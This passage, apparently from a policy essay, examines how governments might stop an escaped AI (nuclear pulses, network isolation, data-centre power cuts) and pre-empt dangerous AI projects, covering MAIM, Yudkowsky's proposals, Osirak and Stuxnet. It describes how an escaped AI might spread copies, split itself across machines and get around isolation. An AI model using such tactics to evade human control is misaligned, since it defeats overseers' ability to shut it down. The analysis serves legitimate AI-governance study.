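The mainland United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 weapons, so the "several" in the reader's comment would leave most of the world's computers untouched. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold:

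1. The pulse would do enough damage. Nobody can be sure of this without trying it. A metal-clad building with no windows reduces the field to about a tenth, and many data centres are built in much this way.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. This is more realistic for a list of known data centres than for whole continents.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover first.
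4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Without convincing advance warning, they would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

The first and third assumptions work against each other. Long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so the electricity grid would probably suffer more than servers inside a shielded building. A grid failure would still cut the AI's power, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and the defenders' own computers. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack.

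Vermeer suggests that the three options might work better in layers, with hunting programs first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and the pulse only if everything else failed. The order matters because each step interferes with the one before it. Hunting programs need the network to reach infected machines and working data centres to run on.

### Preparing for the hunt

The study concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had spread around the world, although hunting programs look somewhat more promising than the alternatives. It recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, since acting alone and in a hurry is dangerous and likely to fail. It also concludes that preventing such a crisis is all the more important because there may be no good response.

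The second conclusion is the most useful for an enforcer. Vermeer assumes that nobody has prepared, and so rules out options that need long negotiations. If governments had already agreed whom to call and what each would switch off, they could act together in many places without breaking the whole internet.

There is little sign of such preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what AI systems could do.

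### When cutting the power locally would be enough

Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, because they can't reach the whole world. Vermeer still thinks they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse wherever the authorities could identify specific targets.

Cutting the network or power to running copies would be enough if defenders knew where every copy was, could get somebody at each site to act, and finished before the AI moved. This is most likely in the first hours after an escape, or when the AI hasn't left its developer. It is also more likely with a very large model than with one small enough for a desktop computer, which could be almost anywhere. A one-terabyte model needs about sixteen H100 chips for each copy, and few buildings outside the data-centre industry contain that many, so defenders would have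 a limited number of operators to call.

An AI can get around this limit by splitting one large model across many small machines, as Clippy does. But the machines then have to pass data along a chain for every token. With 20 home computers in the chain and a delay of 50 milliseconds between each pair, a single token takes about a second. The AI could work on many texts at once to make up for this, though each would still be slow. A scattered copy also stops if defenders cut off enough of its machines, whereas a copy that fits on one server can keep running after it loses its connection.

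Defenders might isolate a server running a rogue AI from the network first and cut its power afterwards. Isolation stops the AI from sending out new copies or attacking anyone else, and leaves the server's memory intact for investigators. If defenders have good reason to think the AI could get around the isolation, they should cut the power at once and accept the loss of evidence.

An electricity company also can't stop a data centre by disconnecting it from the grid, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators, commonly with enough fuel for a day or more. Someone inside has to shut down the backup supply or the servers. If the operator refuses, the police may need to enter the building. If the operator knows which racks are affected, it can limit the harm to other customers by switching off only those.

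An emergency cut-off can also become a weapon, as LevAIthan's managers discover. If a trained person on site had to confirm each order, the cut-off would take a few minutes longer, but a false alarm or a forged message would be much less dangerous.

The group in the earlier example has twelve servers in the cold store and no generator, so the power company could stop them all within minutes. Cutting the power there would not affect the copies at the cloud provider, and no power cut can affect a copy that isn't running, like the one that left the country on a drive.

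The same is true of the twelve servers once they are off. The weights are still on their drives, so as soon as the group found another building, it could restart the AI. Police would have to seize the drives to prevent that.

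## Destroying rival AI projects before they finish

An enforcer can destroy an AI project while its builders are still collecting chips or training the model, instead of waiting to isolate a server or cut its power once a rogue AI is running. Acting early gives the enforcer a fixed target and no escaped copies to chase. Novelists have imagined enforcers who police whole galaxies this way, and since 2022 writers on AI strategy have discussed whether governments should sabotage or bomb AI projects.

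Many of their intended targets are not rogue AIs. A government that trains a model in its own data centre is entitled to control it, even if that alarms its rivals. The model would count as rogue if it escaped that control, or if its builders were secretly breaching a treaty.

### The Eschaton's rule

In Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), an AI called the Eschaton appears in the 21st century and moves nine-tenths of humanity to other planets. It leaves them one commandment, not to violate causality within its "historic light cone", the region of space and time from which an event could affect the Eschaton's past. In practice, nobody may travel back in time, because a traveller could prevent the Eschaton from ever existing.

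The Eschaton destroys any civilisation that even experiments with time travel, according to Strange Horizons. Fourmilab lists the Eschaton's methods, which include hitting planets with objects at enormous speed and blowing up stars to sterilise everything nearby. Mark Read's *Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* (2010) adds that the United Nations also enforces the rule because it fears being caught up in the punishment.

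Stross defines the offence precisely but says much less about how the Eschaton learns of it. The Eschaton tells people in its message that it exists in their future, so perhaps it remembers their crimes as history. No real enforcer could copy that method, and it isn't reliable even in the novels. According to TV Tropes, in the sequel, *Iron Sunrise*, the Eschaton has no "future" memories of one hostile group and worries that this means the group will win.

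The one act of enforcement that readers see up close is, by contrast, ordinary sabotage by an insider, which a real intelligence service might attempt. A repressive state, the New Republic, plans to send a fleet to a distant colony along a route that loops through time. The Eschaton's agent, Martin Springfield, is an engineer whom the navy has hired to upgrade its ships' drives. He puts a 16-microsecond error into the software, which delays the fleet slightly and is meant to make the plan look unworkable.

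By contrast, Stross mostly doesn't explain how the Eschaton knows which planets to destroy, and he had little need to. In a discussion hosted by Lebkowsky (2003), *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, he described the Eschaton partly as a way to allow faster-than-light travel without breaking the rules of cause and effect.

### The Inhibitors' bait

In Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000), ancient machines called the Inhibitors have a sensor for detecting intelligent life, which they periodically wipe out. SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair* treats this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no other civilisations in such a large galaxy.

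The Inhibitors leave devices in places that a curious species will want to explore once it has starships, so they don't have to watch every planet. One device is inside Cerberus, an artificial planet disguised as a natural one. In the summary on Revelation Space Wiki, a human crew member named Khouri knows about the device and argues against going any closer, but a shipmate attacks Cerberus anyway. The Sun Stealer, an alien program meant to draw the Inhibitors' attention, then takes over their ship's computers. In the publisher's description of the sequel on Powell's, humanity has triggered the machines "accidentally".

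Security engineers use a similar trick called a honeypot, such as a fake server or password that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. A developer could leave a worthless file labelled as model weights on its network and investigate anyone who copied it. But bait can't catch a thief who ignores it, and although taking it shows what someone can do, it doesn't show what they intend. The Inhibitors don't care about intentions, so they kill peaceful explorers too.

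### "Burn all GPUs"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known example of pre-emption by an AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that the first group to build a very powerful and obedient AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI work.

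Yudkowsky said in the same passage that he did not advocate this. He used it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He chose an act he could honestly disown because he thought the real candidates were too far outside acceptable debate to discuss. People who quote the phrase as his plan have misread him.

He rejected it as a plan partly because the search would be so difficult. Tiny machines would have to find GPUs throughout a complicated world, and he thought building an AI that could be trusted to direct them would be needlessly hard. Taken literally, the task would include the GPUs in hundreds of millions of home computers. Even nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a far cruder method, could not realistically reach them all.

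### Airstrikes on data centres

In a March 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky seriously proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. After readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even if the target's government might respond with nuclear weapons.

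The article names one source of evidence, sales records, and otherwise relies on whatever "intelligence" can discover. Its airstrikes therefore depend on first finding the data centre by other means.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

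In the book, if a country refuses to join the treaty and starts building a large data centre, the treaty powers first explain that the project frightens them and ask the country to stop. If it refuses, they warn that they will destroy the site with cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, and they carry out the threat even if the country has nuclear weapons. This is gentler in tone than the 2023 article and gives the country more chances to back down, but both end with an attack on the data centre.

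MIRI's draft treaty puts more weight on incentives. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out could face economic sanctions. The draft also explains why attacking a single project might achieve little. If the United States stopped work alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Destroying only the leading project would therefore delay progress by roughly the time the runner-up needed to catch up.

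### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that pre-emption could work without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper considers a country whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the AI, which would put everyone in danger, or keep control and possibly dominate every other country. Either way, the country that is behind has a reason to wreck the project before it is finished.

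They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They present it as a description of the situation that already exists between the great powers, which could disable each other's projects in several ways. Their example of an escalation ladder runs as follows:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking employees' phones |
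| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often, stealing weights |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage would resemble Springfield's error in the drive software. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might blame a disappointing result on bad luck. Including stolen weights on this step is odd, because theft leaves the victim's project running and creates another copy of the model. In *AI 2027*, China gains from stealing Agent-2, but the theft doesn't stop OpenBrain.

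Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff will last only if governments maintain it. Each power has to know the steps of the escalation ladder and believe that the others will use them, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. In their view, governments should develop better cyberattacks so that they seldom need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway. Governments should also agree not to fortify these sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They should keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes, and accept inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers.

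### How good detection would have to be

A simple calculation shows how much this kind of deterrence depends on detection. Suppose a government would gain V if its secret project succeeded and lose L if a rival destroyed it. Let *d* be the chance that the rival discovers the project in time, and *s* the chance that the rival's attack then works. The government will stay out of the race only if

d × s > V ÷ (V + L)

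If the government values success nine times as much as what it would lose if the project were destroyed, the right-hand side is 0.9. A rival whose attacks always worked would then have to detect at least 90% of such projects to deter the government. If its attacks worked only 80% of the time, even perfect detection would not be enough.

The rival can make up for this by threatening something more valuable than the project, which is why the top of the ladder includes targets unrelated to AI. If L were as large as V, the required figure would fall to 50%. But a threat that large may be hard to believe when the evidence against the project is weak.

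The threat also loses its effect if the rival attacks projects that follow the rules, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to follow them. Inspections would therefore protect both countries, provided that the inspectors could tell which projects were breaking the rules.

### Unclear thresholds

Critics questioned MAIM within weeks. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. An AI project becomes threatening gradually and mostly out of sight, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

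Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. But AIs already do part of the research at leading companies, and there is no clear line between extensive help and full automation. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in April 2025 that governments would need a clearer and earlier trigger, because by the time they recognised a recursion it might be too late to act. If research sped up tenfold, a rival that took a month to notice would have allowed ten months' worth of progress at the usual pace.

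In a reply to critics later that year, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence needs neither perfectly sharp thresholds nor perfect visibility. Nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades, and vagueness can make a cautious government stay further from the line. Karl Mueller partly supports this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, where he notes that a precise red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it. But a government that cannot tell which side of the line it is on may be attacked for work it thought was permitted.

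### Hidden and scattered projects

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imagined one. Counting chips and data centres can be misleading when better methods let a company achieve more with less hardware, as many people who had underestimated DeepSeek learned from its success in January 2025.

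Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to fill this gap, and say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That is plausible, but a spy who reads the staff's messages learns only what the staff know. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's employees took weeks to understand what AI agents on their own computers were doing. A foreign intelligence service that read all their messages might have taken just as long.

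Their argument against burying a data centre is stronger. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would be difficult to cool and even harder to expand, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with construction. Their claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres is less convincing, because an old aluminium works could hide one well.

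Mueller says a country could protect its AI projects through concealment and redundancy, among other methods, and suggests spreading the projects among allies. Suppose a project has ten sites, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who missed one site would still have destroyed most of the chips, which could slow the project greatly. But if the surviving site held a copy of the weights, the builders would not have to start again.

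### Escalation and blame

The most serious objection to the upper part of the ladder is that attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. But if a government had cut its data centres off from outside networks, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, its rivals might have to consider missile strikes sooner than they hoped.

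Placing data centres in remote areas would save lives if they were attacked, but it may also make an attack more tempting. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions the opposite measure, putting likely targets near civilians so that an enemy sees a greater risk of escalation and is less willing to attack.

Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to deter most large physical attacks on American or Chinese AI, since crippling either country's industry would take more than a few small strikes. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, especially if the attacker thinks nobody could prove who was responsible. A state that is losing the race may also not fear retaliation against its own AI projects, because they are weaker than the ones it would destroy. But it may not want to attack at all. Mueller points out that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then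 copy it.

Secrecy causes a further problem for MAIM. Sabotage that looks like bad luck may delay a project, but the victim won't learn that anyone is willing to stop the project and so has no reason to give it up. In a tense period, a government might also mistake an ordinary training failure for sabotage and retaliate.

States also sometimes decide against pre-emption even when they have a target. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. They held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

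### Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most famous case in which a state did strike. Iraq had openly bought the reactor from France, and it stood at a known nuclear centre near Baghdad. Iraq said the reactor was for research, but Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

The campaign followed steps much like those in the MAIM ladder. In April 1979, saboteurs in France blew up parts for the reactor that were waiting to be shipped. In June 1980, an Egyptian scientist who worked for the Iraqi programme was murdered in his Paris hotel room. Many writers attribute both attacks to Israel. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed and wrecked the reactor. Israel attacked before the reactor began operating, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

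Israel therefore knew the reactor's location, supplier and approximate timetable, but was less sure what Iraq would do with it. Critics of the attack argue that the design was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt. Supporters reply that Iraq could have expelled them, and that without the attack it might have had a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

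Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used newly available Iraqi sources to reassess the attack in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She concluded that it made Iraq more determined to build a bomb and set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

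It also made the next target harder to find. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, according to a survey of the air campaign commissioned by the US Air Force. After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had more than twenty.

### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues model covert sabotage on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

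Natanz contained thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast to enrich uranium for fuel or bombs. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the site in 2002, and international inspectors visited it regularly. The attackers also knew how the plant's equipment was set up. Their code checked for particular industrial controllers, connected as they were at Natanz, and left other equipment alone. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a contractor's computer or a portable drive.

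One version of Stuxnet made the centrifuges spin too fast for about 15 minutes and, weeks later, slowed them almost to a stop. Meanwhile, operators saw normal readings. Centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, which helped hide the sabotage. But the worm spread to computers far outside Natanz, and in June 2010 a security company in Belarus discovered it.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of Stuxnet. American officials privately estimated that the whole sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), arguing that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period when the worm was supposed to be limiting it, and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix. The dispute is hard to settle because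 analysts don't know how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm. The programme survived, and Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025, fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered.

### What a strike would do to an AI project

Both targets were large fixed sites that other people had already found, and a big training run would be a similar target. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so an attacker who found it in the first few weeks would have time to plan. The cluster's cooling equipment would also be easy to damage.

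Unlike a reactor, though, a half-trained model can be copied. Engineers routinely save a model's weights during training to recover from faults. If a missile destroys the cluster after eight months but the builders have a recent copy elsewhere, they can finish in six more weeks once they find another 10,000 chips. If the missile also destroys the only copy, they lose all eight months of training.

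That favours striking early, before there is much to save and ideally before the chips are running. But the evidence is weaker then, because a half-built data centre may look the same whether its owner plans to train a dangerous model or run a video service. The attacker would be asking other governments to accept a bombing based on a guess about its future use. Israel faced the same difficulty when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

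Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping chips and weights out of the hands of terrorists and other small groups. They don't rely on MAIM against such groups, whose behaviour they consider less predictable than that of major powers. Once a group has both chips and weights, it is too late to pre-empt the training, because somebody else has already finished it. The people in the cold store didn't need a nine-month training run or a site visible from space. If their government knew the address, it could send the police. If the building were abroad and the local authorities refused to act, an airstrike might destroy all twelve servers, but it would also hit a port town and wouldn't stop the other copies.
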